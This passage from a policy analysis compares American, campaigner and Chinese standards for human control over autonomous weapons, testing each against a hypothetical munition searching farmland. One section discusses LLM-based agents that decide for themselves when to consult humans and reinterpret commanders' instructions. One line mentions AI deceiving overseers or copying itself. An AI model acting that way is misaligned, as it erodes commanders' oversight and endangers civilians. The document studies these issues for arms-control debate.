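The group accepted that one attack may include several target objects. But control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a separate, timely assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

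Article 36 also thought the ministry had misunderstood the law. The ministry's doctrine treated distinction and proportionality as difficult problems for software. The group held that proportionality has no exact tipping point for software to find, and that it requires a moral judgment from a person who could have decided otherwise.

People soon began to use the phrase without "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that this led people to interpret it differently, as control over the weapon system, over its critical functions, or over individual attacks. The farmland commander has some control over the weapon system, since she decides where it goes and what it looks for. The dispute is over whether she also controls the individual attack.

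In a later paper for the Geneva meetings, Article 36 (2016) gave a legal reason for requiring human control over individual attacks. The law of war places its duties on people and attaches many of them to an "attack". The group inferred that a person must judge each attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances of the time, and that a machine cannot go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. It feared that "attack" would otherwise be read so broadly that a single approval could cover a whole operation, including strikes that nobody had assessed.

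The paper also argued that control decreases as a search covers a larger area and lasts longer, partly because the commander's own intentions may change during a long search. Areas can be compared this way only if their surroundings are similar, since a large patch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land.

The United States and the campaigners for "meaningful human control" agree on more than their terms suggest. Both hold that people, never machines, make the legal judgments about an attack. Both also give the example of a person who presses a fire button because a computer recommends it. The United States says that this person has control but exercises little judgment, while Article 36 says that this is not human control in any substantive sense. Both criticise this behaviour, but the campaigners include judgment in what they mean by control.

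The disagreement is about how specific the judgment has to be. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed that the expert group accept that the law permits a weapon to select and engage targets the commander did not know about when activating it, which is the opposite of what the campaigners infer. The proposal included conditions, which the farmland attack can be used to test.

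### A version closer to the Pentagon's

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how people already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that a person supervises without approving each shot. Few people regard these weapons as out of control, so Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition of meaningful human control that excluded them would be impractical and would miss what is new about autonomy.

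They had a particular definition in mind. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had perfect awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back. They preferred the more modest "adequate" information of the 2013 campaign paper, and proposed three components of their own:

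1. People make informed and conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training give them effective control over how they use the weapon.

A fire-and-forget missile can satisfy all three components, because a trained operator knows how it will behave and where its limits are. The result is close to the directive, and one reason is Scharre's background. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes him as having led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, which he did before he wrote on meaningful human control. His role doesn't make the three components wrong, but it means their overlap with the directive is not independent evidence that the two sides were converging.

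Horowitz and Scharre also distinguished two purposes for the phrase. Some people use it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. Others want a new rule that would make a weapon illegal if it lacked meaningful human control, even if it could comply with all existing law. They asked supporters of a new rule what problem it would solve, and found three concerns in the literature: that nobody would be accountable for a malfunction, that people would stop being morally responsible for killing, and that a faulty weapon might attack many wrong targets.

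The International Committee of the Red Cross made more concrete proposals in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target (such as allowing only objects that are military by nature), on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use (such as allowing them only where no civilians are present). It also asked for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The Red Cross did not specify how long or over how large an area a weapon could operate. But an inspector or a court could check whether a weapon had a time limit more easily than whether human control had been meaningful.

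### What would make the approval sufficient

The table lists the facts that the farmland commander's approval requires. The "campaign version" combines the 2013 and 2016 papers, and the "three-component version" is from 2015. The American column includes the legal conditions that the United States proposed in 2020, because the directive's phrase would mean very little without them.

| Fact | American standard | Campaign version | Three-component version |
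|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers have tested the munition and its operators have trained with it | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The commander knows how often it mistakes other vehicles for launchers | Needed, as far as the information is available | Needed | Needed |
| She has recent information about civilians in the area | Needed, as far as it is available | Needed | Needed if the attack's lawfulness depends on it |
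| Somebody has identified the particular launchers | Not needed | Needed, on a strict reading | Probably not needed |
| Somebody can call the munition off at 14:20 | Not required by the phrase itself | May be needed, because the search is long | Not needed |

The American standard depends mostly on the second and third rows. The United States described two ways for a commander to respect distinction when she does not know the specific target. She can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters, or she can aim at a kind of target that is military and use a weapon reliable enough to hit only that kind. Farmland is not a military objective, so respecting distinction here depends entirely on the munition's reliability.

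To weigh the expected harm to civilians, she must then use whatever information is available about which civilians will be in the area during the search, how well the munition picks out military objectives, what a hit would do to people nearby, how many military objectives are likely to be in the area, and how well any precautions work.

The munition's chance of attacking the right target also depends on the number of military objectives relative to other vehicles, which is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. If the area contains 2 launchers and 200 farm vehicles, searching all of them would produce on average about two correct matches and two false ones, so the vehicle it attacks is about as likely to be a farm vehicle as a launcher. With only 10 farm vehicles, there would be about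 19 correct matches for every false one. She uses the same munition and presses the same button in both cases, but her approval would be very hard to defend in the area with 200 farm vehicles.

The approval could meet the American standard if a reconnaissance drone had shown almost empty fields at 13:50, the munition had performed well in tests over similar ground, and it would destroy itself if it found no target by 15:00. The United States lists self-destruct mechanisms, warnings and monitoring as possible precautions. The approval would not meet the standard if she knew only that the rockets had come from somewhere in the area and that the harvest was under way.

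The campaigners would ask for more than empty fields. Nobody has told the commander why this vehicle came up as a target, because no particular vehicle had been identified at 14:00. Her approval would probably meet their standard if scouts had seen the launchers in one small wood, she had limited the attack to that wood, and someone who could call it off was watching. But then she would have selected a discrete group of launchers, and the directive might well classify the munition as semi-autonomous. The facts that satisfy the campaigners can therefore make the attack one that the Pentagon does not regard as autonomous.

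The campaigners might not apply their test as strictly as this suggests. The 2013 paper mentions ships' anti-missile guns and artillery shells that sense their own targets, and it acknowledges the argument that using them is lawful when the operator understands the sensor and controls the place and time. Article 36 also conceded in 2016 that existing law does not straightforwardly confine autonomous weapons to a very narrow role. A supporter of "meaningful human control" could therefore accept the 40-minute attack over an empty desert without contradiction.

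### Two undefined adjectives

Critics of the directive complain that "appropriate" sets no minimum. Without one, an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon has fallen below the standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition that human judgment has value, but thought the Department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticised the new text for keeping significant loopholes from the old one.

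US officials reply that no fixed level of human judgment would suit every case. A rule strict enough for the farmland would disable a ship's missile defence, and one loose enough for the ship would permit too much on land. This is a good argument against a single level but a weaker one against having any minimum, since the Department could set different minimums for missile defence and for attacks on vehicles near civilians.

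Defenders of the directive can also point to its other requirements, such as testing, legal review and limits on time and area. These exclude bad weapons, but they mostly set a minimum for the weapon's performance. A very reliable munition could meet them with very little human judgment involved, and the dispute is about whether that is acceptable.

In *A human touch*, Saxon (2016) predicted that as machines get faster, the pressure to use their speed for military advantage will eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". The 2018 paper's statement that autonomous functions will be the more appropriate choice in more and more situations fits his prediction rather well, although the Americans presented it as progress.

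Others complain that "meaningful" is just as vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only seems to resolve the problem. The United States objected in 2018 that people interpret "human control" in too many ways for a useful discussion.

Article 36 largely conceded this. It replied that "meaningful" marks a gap for governments to fill, and that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same gap. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word states a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context. This fairly answers objections to the adjective alone, but the gap also means that governments could adopt the phrase and settle very little. In the 40-minute attack, for example, two groups can both use the words "meaningful human control"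 and disagree about whether the commander has it.

The campaigners' phrase is less vague than the American one, however. They applied it to individual attacks and clearly rejected the idea that setting a weapon's parameters is enough by itself. The American phrase excludes nothing so definite. Pentagon officials decide what is "appropriate" for each weapon, whereas the campaigners wanted governments to negotiate what is "meaningful". The later Geneva wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", draws on both phrases.

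### When an AI agent prepares the decision

Both phrases assume that the commander forms her own view of the situation before 14:00. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that some new AI systems undermine this assumption. These systems are agents built on large language models. An agent plans a task, uses tools such as sensors and databases, checks and remembers the results, and tries again. Davidovic is concerned with agents that manage a battle or do data fusion, which means combining drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture.

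In one of her examples, a commander tells the agent in ordinary language that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent compares the camera feeds, finds that three show a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer with reasons. Programmers of older systems had to specify such goals in advance.

Davidovic argues that the qualities that make the agent useful also move the important judgments away from people. The agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a human. It interprets its instructions, including the rules about consulting. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as things change, and its memory affects how it treats the next case. As a modest minimum, she proposes that human judgment should be a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. She thinks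 human judgment no longer meets that minimum when an agent has done the fusion and analysis. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for these tasks in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, though she considers a ban unrealistic.

In the farmland attack, an agent might have analyzed the radar tracks and patrol reports, inferred that the rockets came from this block of land, and shown the commander a recommended area and target profile at 13:58. She approves it two minutes later. Her approval looks the same as before, but she may not know which reports the agent discounted, or that slightly different weights would have led it to recommend the next valley.

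Davidovic considers several objections. One is that people already exercised judgment when they developed and tested the agent. She accepts that humans need not decide every step, but thinks this earlier judgment is too remote once the agent has reinterpreted everyone's intentions. Another is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She answers that the agent does too much too quickly for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system, which would itself do some interpreting. She leaves open whether supervision of this kind could be enough.

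A harder objection is that a human still makes the final decision, but how much that helps depends on what else the human knows. The American commentaries of 2020 have a usable test for relying on a machine's assessment of a target: how rarely the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the decision-maker gives its assessment the right weight beside other information, and how urgent the decision is. A commander with her own drone video and ten minutes to look at it could pass this test and overrule the agent, but one who gets a new recommendation every few minutes and has no other source probably could not. If the agent learns from its own memory, its error rate is also hard to know, because the rate testers measured last month may no longer hold.

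Davidovic's argument is philosophical, and she reports no experiment on how officers behave with such agents. Her main example is Lattice, a command system from the defence company Anduril, though she says there is no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. American policy is nonetheless moving toward using such agents. She quotes the Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which plans agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and cites a $100 million prize for software that would let people command autonomous vehicles in plain language.

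If she is right, the problem is at least as serious for the American "human judgment" standard as for "meaningful human control", because the United States itself uses the operator who approves whatever the system recommends as an example of control without judgment. But the directive does not cover stand-alone advisory software, so its senior reviewers would not have to ask whether the commander at 14:00 was exercising any judgment.

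## What China means by controllability and human-machine interaction

In its official papers of 2021, 2022 and 2025, China describes the human role in three ways. It wants AI to be *kekong* (可控), literally "able to be controlled", and weapon systems to be under human control, and in 2021 it asked for "human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life. It adopts neither the American phrase "human judgment" nor the campaigners' "meaningful human control", and it has not explained in these papers how its three ideas fit together. The fullest explanation comes from Chinese experts, who do not speak for the government.

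### The control clauses of 2021

Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, called the 2021 paper his country's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). Most of its eight headings concern relations between states, such as arms races, rule-making and help for developing countries. The clauses on control appear under two headings, one on technological security and the other on research and development.

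Under technological security, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants countries to "keep improving the security, reliability and manageability of AI technologies". This is a matter of degree, and it applies to AI in general, including software that is not part of any weapon. The next sentence is about weapons and sounds absolute: relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". (The clause after it, on people being able to suspend a weapon, asks only for efforts.)

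The word "relevant" leaves the scope open. If it means every weapon that contains AI, the rule covers a homing missile that uses a neural network to recognise ships. Operators cannot steer many of these missiles after launch, so either the missiles break the rule or human control before launch satisfies it. If "relevant" means only highly autonomous weapons, the rule is much narrower. China has not had to choose between these readings because no official has to apply the rule to an actual missile.

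China does not specify whether "under human control" means that people must control the weapon as a whole or each attack, so the phrase has the same weakness as the British minister's 2013 promise. The commander who sent a munition to search farmland for rocket launchers could fairly claim that it was under human control, even though nobody had seen the vehicle it hit.

On research and development, China asks countries to consider the combat environment and the characteristics of the weapon, and then to "implement necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons". Much like "appropriate" in the American standard, "necessary" lets the human role vary with the weapon and the setting, and neither government sets a minimum.

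### One Chinese word, two English ones

In the English versions of its papers, China wanted weapons to be "manageable" in 2022 and AI to be "controllable" in 2025. In ordinary English, a manageable risk is one that people can live with, whereas a controllable aircraft goes where the pilot steers it. Someone who read only the English versions might therefore think that Beijing had tightened its standard.

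China used the same Chinese term, 可控, in 2022 and 2025 but rendered it differently in English. China (2022), a working paper on autonomous weapons presented as a continuation of the 2021 proposals, called in English for the weapons concerned to be "secure, reliable, manageable". The Chinese words are 安全、可靠、可控, as quoted in *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a document for the United Nations from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "secure, reliable, and controllable" in English. The Chinese version, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, has the same three adjectives as in 2022, in the same order.

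The English version of the 2021 paper lists the same three qualities in the same order, and the Tsinghua experts cite that paper as a source for their definition of controllability, so its "manageability" is probably another translation of *kekong*.

The translators are not very consistent about other words either. The 2025 document translates 安全 as "secure" near the beginning and "safety" near the end, although engineers usually distinguish security against attackers from safety against accidents. Translations by China's Ministry of National Defense also vary. In its bilingual statement *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), spokesman Wu Qian answered a question about reports of a possible US-Chinese deal on military AI. In Chinese, he wanted weapons to remain under human control forever, but the English omits "forever".

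| Text | Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 working paper | 安全、可靠、可控 | safe/secure, reliable, controllable | "secure, reliable, manageable" |
| 2022 working paper | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | "always under human control" |
| 2023 Defence Ministry statement | 永远处于人类控制之下 | forever under human control | "ensure human control over these weapon systems" |
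| 2025 UN document | 安全、可靠、可控 | safe/secure, reliable, controllable | "secure, reliable, and controllable" |
| 2025 UN document | 由人控制相关武器系统 | people control the relevant weapon systems | "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" |

China also applies *kekong* ("controllable") to different things. The term referred to weapon systems in 2022 and to AI technologies in 2025, when a separate clause required people to control the weapons. The distinction matters because an engineer can make software more controllable without anyone supervising the weapon that runs it.

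The 2025 document covers the human role in less detail than the 2021 paper. It keeps human control of weapons and human responsibility, but it mentions neither human-machine interaction nor the ability to suspend a weapon. China has probably not withdrawn those two ideas, since the 2025 document cites the 2021 paper approvingly, but a reader who relies on the latest text alone will miss them.

In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump also called for "controllable" AI. Both governments now use the word in official English texts, but neither defines it there.

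### The parallel glossaries

Experts from the two countries have at least tried to define it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua centre have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Each team found it needed to know what the other meant by its terms, so each wrote a list of its own. The American list, Brookings (2024), and the Chinese list, available in English as Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), both date from 30 August 2024.

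Neither list is official. The American experts drew on government publications where they could, but they write that official policy supersedes their definitions. The Chinese working group's 14 members included two professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The group is close enough to the military to know its vocabulary, so its list is better evidence of Chinese usage than an outsider's translation would be, though it does not show what orders PLA officers must follow.

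| Term | Tsinghua CISS | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | The same as "human control": human judgment enters research, development, deployment and use, and people can direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what the system does | The ability to understand, regulate and manage how an AI system decides and what it produces |
| Human judgment | No separate entry; part of controllability | The standard in the Pentagon's directive |
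| Ability to switch a system off | Part of controllability | Part of "governability", a separate term |
| Meaningful human control | Human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike | Informed decisions, enough information to act lawfully, and a tested weapon with trained operators |
| Human-machine interaction | Exchange of information between users and computers to complete a task | Operators' engagement with unmanned systems to achieve a mission |

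The Chinese definition of controllability is broader than the American one. It covers the whole life of the system, treats human judgment as part of control, as the campaigners do, and includes accountability mechanisms so that a human is always ultimately responsible. The American definition describes a system that people can understand and manage, and the American list puts judgment and deactivation under other headings. When a Chinese negotiator says "controllability", the term therefore corresponds to at least three entries in the American list.

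The difference affects how each side would classify a weapon. Suppose a missile has simple guidance software that its engineers understand completely, but no radio link after launch. By the American definition, the missile could well be controllable, because people understand how it decides and have regulated its behaviour in advance. By the Chinese definition it probably is not, because nobody can intervene in the flight or end it. (One could read the "or" in the Chinese list of abilities as making any single one sufficient, but a system that people could supervise and never stop would be a strange example of control.)

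The reverse case is a drone with a very dependable off switch and a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The Chinese experts treat explainability as a separate quality, so they might consider the drone controllable. The Americans require an understanding of how the system makes decisions, which the drone's operators may not have.

Controllability also seems to have mattered to the Chinese experts earlier than to the American ones. Ten terms on the American list, including "AI controllability", fall outside the five headings that the lists share. Brookings added exactly ten terms after August 2024, so the first American version probably had no entry for controllability.

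### Who confirms the target

The Chinese experts note that "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term" and that scholars invented it. The experts understand it to mean that people confirm the critical steps, such as checking the target, locking on to it and carrying out the strike, so that the decision does not rest entirely on sensors or an AI system. The Chinese version is slightly stronger because it refers to *final* confirmation by humans.

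This is stricter than the American idea. The Brookings experts use the three components that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015, and a fire-and-forget missile can satisfy all of them. The munition over the farmland might satisfy them too, if the commander knew enough about the area. It would fail on the Chinese reading because no person confirmed the vehicle before the munition dived. An American and a Chinese negotiator could therefore agree on the phrase in English but disagree about whether that attack met it.

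The experts' reading may also explain why Beijing avoids the phrase "meaningful human control." If Chinese officials share that reading, promising meaningful human control would commit them to having a human in the loop for every strike, which the phrase "under human control" does not.

The Chinese wording for "meaningful human control" is unsettled. The Tsinghua glossary uses 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control". *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023), a report the same centre published the year before, uses 有意义的, the more literal translation of "meaningful".

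Other entries in the Tsinghua list give machines a larger role than the entry on meaningful human control suggests. Under "target confirmation", the AI system verifies a target's identity and confirms that the target is lawful under the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Under "operation authorization", commanders can authorize an AI system to decide and act within set limits, under human supervision. Another entry provides for a review of the machine's decision, including its legality, but does not specify that a person carries it out.

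These definitions show that the experts regard legal decisions by machines as compatible with the ordinary vocabulary of command. They are not recommendations, so they don't prove that the experts want machines to make those decisions. The entry on target confirmation is hard to reconcile with China's 2016 doubt that autonomous weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and with the American position that only people make the legal judgments about an attack.

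### Whether China ever endorsed the campaigners' phrase

Some Western accounts attribute the phrase "meaningful human control" to China. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Mako writes that Chinese delegates have consistently maintained that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. That paraphrase is reasonable if the phrase means some kind of human oversight, but it isn't China's wording, and it suggests that China agrees with the campaigners more than it does. China's official papers use only "human control", without an adjective that could add a condition.

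In 2016, China called both "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" vague. The complaint came up again in Geneva two years later. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) quotes a passage saying that the two concepts "need to be further elaborated and clarified" before governments can design measures against weapons that break away from human control. Devitt credits the passage to the annex of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The chair alone took responsibility for that annex, which summarizes the discussion.

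Devitt's quotation names no country, so it records an opinion from the meeting but does not establish that China held it. China may well have made the point, since it submitted a paper to the same session and had complained in similar terms before. But the point could also have come from another delegation, because the same summary says that some unnamed delegations saw difficulties with the notion of human control, although many supported it.

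### Interaction through a weapon's life

The Tsinghua CISS definition of human-machine interaction is close to the one in a computing textbook, which covers buttons, screens and speech recognition. It describes people and computers exchanging information to complete a task together, and its sources include a national standard on user-centred design. A soldier who reads a drone's battery level is interacting with the drone in this sense, as is one who approves an attack, and the definition alone gives no reason to require that approval.

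The discussions in Geneva gave the term more content. In 2018 the chair showed delegates a diagram of the points at which people affect a weapon, and the CCW Group of Governmental Experts listed six:

- political direction before development begins
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, and command and control
- use, including the possibility of aborting an attack
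- assessment after use

For the farmland munition, a minister might first decide that the army may have weapons that search for targets. Engineers would then set how closely a vehicle must match the stored profile, testers would measure how often the munition confuses launchers with farm trucks, and the commander would draw the search area. An operator with a radio link could abort the attack. Afterwards, investigators could compare the wreck with the profile and tell the engineers what to change. China probably meant something like this in 2021 by interaction across "the entire life cycle", although its paper does not list stages.

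There is a good case for considering human control across several stages, because an operator who approves each target can't make up for a badly chosen target profile or for tests in the wrong terrain. In 2018, some delegations argued that no single point can describe the whole human role and warned against treating the human in the loop as a "silver bullet".

But a life-cycle approach also lets governments count early control as a substitute for control during an attack. The same summary records the view that people already exert control during research and development. On that view, a military could carefully build a munition that nobody can contact in flight and still claim that people controlled it throughout. Defenders of the approach replied that spreading control over many points does not dilute responsibility, because people remain accountable at each one, but this does not address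 whether anyone could have stopped the attack.

China's clause can be read as requiring human interaction after launch or as allowing an attack without it, and the 2021 paper does not settle which reading is right. "Across the entire life cycle" suggests interaction at every stage, including the attack. Yet the clause requires only "necessary" interaction, and the combat environment helps to determine what is necessary. If the enemy is jamming every radio signal, a commander could argue that the environment leaves no room for interaction after launch. A stricter reader would answer that the munition should not be launched under such conditions.

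### "Human primacy" in March 2026

On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defense about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had relied heavily on AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In his answer, which appears in Chinese and English in the ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, spokesman Jiang Bin warned against letting AI influence decisions about war too much and against giving algorithms power over life and death. In the English text, he said that "human primacy must be upheld in military applications of AI".

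The Chinese for "human primacy" is 由人主导, roughly "people take the leading role". The regulatory news service MLex translates it as "human-led" in *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026). Leading is arguably looser than controlling, since a general can lead a campaign without controlling any particular missile. But the phrase covers all military uses of AI, including software that recommends targets or plans an operation, whereas the 2021 clause covered only weapon systems. Jiang's warning about decisions also applies to the kind of advisory software that the American directive leaves out.

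The English text also requires that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text has no such clause, at least in the version on Tencent's news site, which credits the ministry's WeChat account. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported the weapons clause in English on the same day, so Tencent did not invent it. It is less certain that the original Chinese lacks the clause, because a repost can omit a line, and only the ministry's own page could confirm it.

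If the Chinese text is complete, the translators may have added the familiar formula from earlier papers. The 2023 statement had the opposite mismatch, with the stronger wording in Chinese, so these differences don't suggest a strict version for foreigners and a loose one for readers at home. One word in one of the two languages is too little evidence for a claim about Chinese policy.

The ministry translated 失控 (*shikong*) in Jiang's headline as "technological runaway", but the term literally means "losing control" and shares its second character with *kekong* ("controllable"), a link lost in the English. To a Chinese reader, a controllable system is clearly one that has not got away from the people who run it. The Brookings experts use "loss of control" more specifically, to mean that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.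 The Chinese concern with control can therefore include both a munition that hits the wrong truck and the much larger fear of an AI that escapes its makers, as in *The Terminator*, which Jiang mentioned.

Jiang also used the statement to criticise Washington. The principle may still be sincere, but the statement contains no procedure or duty that would bind the PLA. China also does not want less military AI in general. On 15 June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

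### What Chinese scholars and military writers add

Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation in three overlapping phases, which begin with machinery, move on to information technology and end with "intelligentization", the use of AI and related technologies in defence. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Xi Jinping urged the PLA in a 2017 speech to speed up this last phase. Officers who follow this guidance have to make weapons more capable of acting by themselves, while Chinese diplomats promise that the weapons will stay under human control. The two aims can be compatible, but they conflict whenever a human check causes a delay.

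Writing for technical readers can focus almost entirely on the first aim. *强军利器的人工智能技术* (Sun, 2026), an article in a Chinese automation journal, presents AI as a pillar of a stronger military. Its abstract and keywords cover combat effectiveness, equipment and simulation, but do not mention human control. One abstract is weak evidence, and many American articles on military technology would look the same.

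The Defense Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an unofficial Chinese draft, is stricter than the government's position. It would ban all use of lethal autonomous weapons, whereas China's proposed ban covers only weapons with five specified traits. It also calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase that official papers avoid, across the whole life cycle. It adds that interaction with AI should not overload people's minds, a practical condition that neither government's standard contains. For example, an operator facing forty alerts may have all the necessary controls but not know which one to use.

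In an interview during the Anthropic dispute, Fudan University researcher Jiang Tianjiao argued on more technical grounds that today's large language models are not predictable, stable or safe enough for direct use in lethal autonomous weapons (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). He wanted governments to agree on red lines soon. A better model might meet his standard, but a rule that a human must confirm each strike would apply however good the model was.

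An article in China Daily, a state newspaper, comes closest to a design specification for *kekong*. It calls for humans to control the process and for interfaces to report regularly to operators so that they can intervene in time. This is more concrete than anything in the 2021 paper, but it depends on a working link and an operator with enough time to use it.

Zhu and two colleagues doubt that operators will have that time. They conducted 21 interviews with members of national delegations and observed six meetings of the expert group, mainly to explain why a US-led group of developed countries and a group of 13 mostly developing ones disagree about human control. They trace the split to unequal capacity for weapons research, unequal resources for negotiating, and different historical experience, including weaker states' fear that powerful ones will test new weapons on their territory. They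 place China in neither group, but near the end they list its 2021 paper with NATO's AI strategy and a Pentagon strategy as examples of major powers using soft ethical rules.

They also claim that developed countries gradually came to accept "human control" under pressure from campaigners and developing states. Their evidence is mixed, since the June 2021 joint paper they cite, by the United States and four allies, emphasised human judgment.

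Their more important argument is that as AI makes battles faster than people can react, major powers will hand more decisions about firing to machines to keep their advantage. They foresee accidents if militaries rush unreliable systems into service, if officers make wrong decisions because they have come to depend on a machine's advice, or if an AI-guided weapon mistakes a dam, a power station or a hospital for a target. The major powers have no agreement on which sensitive targets such weapons must leave alone.

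## Whether a human must be able to stop the weapon

China's papers call for people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time after starting it. The US Department of Defense requires weapons to stop by themselves if they cannot finish within set limits, but it requires a human override for only some of them. In Geneva in 2026, however, the Chinese delegation asked for much less than China's papers do.

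### China's two suspension clauses

In one sentence of the 2021 paper, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" but that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Lawyers distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. A navy breaches a duty of result whenever nobody can stop one of its weapons, whatever the reason, but it meets a duty of effort if it fits a decent radio link, even if the enemy later jams the link.

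The English version reads as a duty to try. The translators could have used stronger wording, as they did in the next sentence, which says that the security of AI data "must be guaranteed".

The English version of the 2021 clause makes suspension a duty of effort, but official translations of Chinese statements on this subject are uneven, so the reading has to be checked against the Chinese verb. The Chinese version of China's 2025 submission to the United Nations clearly distinguishes effort from result, using 确保 ("ensure") for human control of weapons and 努力 ("strive") for reducing collateral casualties. If the Chinese text of the 2021 clause uses 努力, suspension is a duty of effort in Chinese too. If it uses only 确保 or 保障 ("guarantee"), suspension is a duty of result and the English understates it.

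In the 2022 working paper, China states without such softening that acceptable weapons "can be suspended by human beings at any time", which describes a result. However, this is part of the definition of a class, and a weapon is not banned just because it fails the test. The English wording also calls for some caution, because the July 2022 copy, China (2022), is headed "Unofficial Translation".

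China also uses two different verbs, "suspend" for acceptable weapons and "terminate" for unacceptable ones. Suspending a weapon suggests a pause, while terminating its operation ends it. An unacceptable weapon is one for which, after the start, "there is no way to terminate the operation", and China does not specify that a person must do the terminating. A timer that shuts a munition down after an hour is arguably a way to terminate it. But the timer would not make the munition acceptable, because human beings must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon.

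### What the directive requires instead

The main American rule, in the Department of Defense's directive, limits the time and area of an attack. A weapon that cannot finish within the intended limits must "terminate the engagement" or get further input from an operator. A munition without a radio cannot receive that input, so its only option is to terminate.

Under the directive, only operator-supervised weapons must let a human stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable, and not every autonomous weapon has to be operator-supervised. Designers have an incentive to include supervision, because an operator-supervised weapon can skip the senior review if it attacks only objects, not people, in certain kinds of local defence. Senior reviewers could insist on an override for other weapons, but no provision obliges them to.

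The interface of every weapon under the directive must give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", but the Department does not specify that the procedures must work after launch. A crew that can switch off a missile's seeker only while the missile is on its launcher might satisfy the rule.

The closest American equivalent to human suspension is the AI principle that the Department calls "governable". It calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The word "deployed" makes this stronger than the interface rule, but the principle is still narrower than China's phrase in several ways:

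- It applies to AI capabilities, so it may not reach a munition that uses a simple sensor and a fixed target profile.
- It applies when a system behaves in unintended ways. If a ceasefire begins while a munition is searching exactly as designed, the commander wants to stop a weapon that is working properly. (An official could stretch the principle to cover this, since the United States argued in 2018 that a strike after a ceasefire is unintended.)
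- It does not specify that a person does the deactivating, so software that detects a fault and shuts the weapon down could arguably be enough.

### What the directive requires when communications fail

In the 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense explicitly required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed not to select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed or deteriorated. If a drone lost its radio link after an operator had sent it to attack a particular truck, it could still hit that truck, but it could not select another. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, and it did not require any weapon to stop.

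The 2023 version dropped the rule, but its definitions preserve part of it. If the Department intends a drone to choose new targets after losing its link, the drone is autonomous in that mode and would normally need senior review. However, officials can now approve what the rule used to prohibit outright for this group of weapons.

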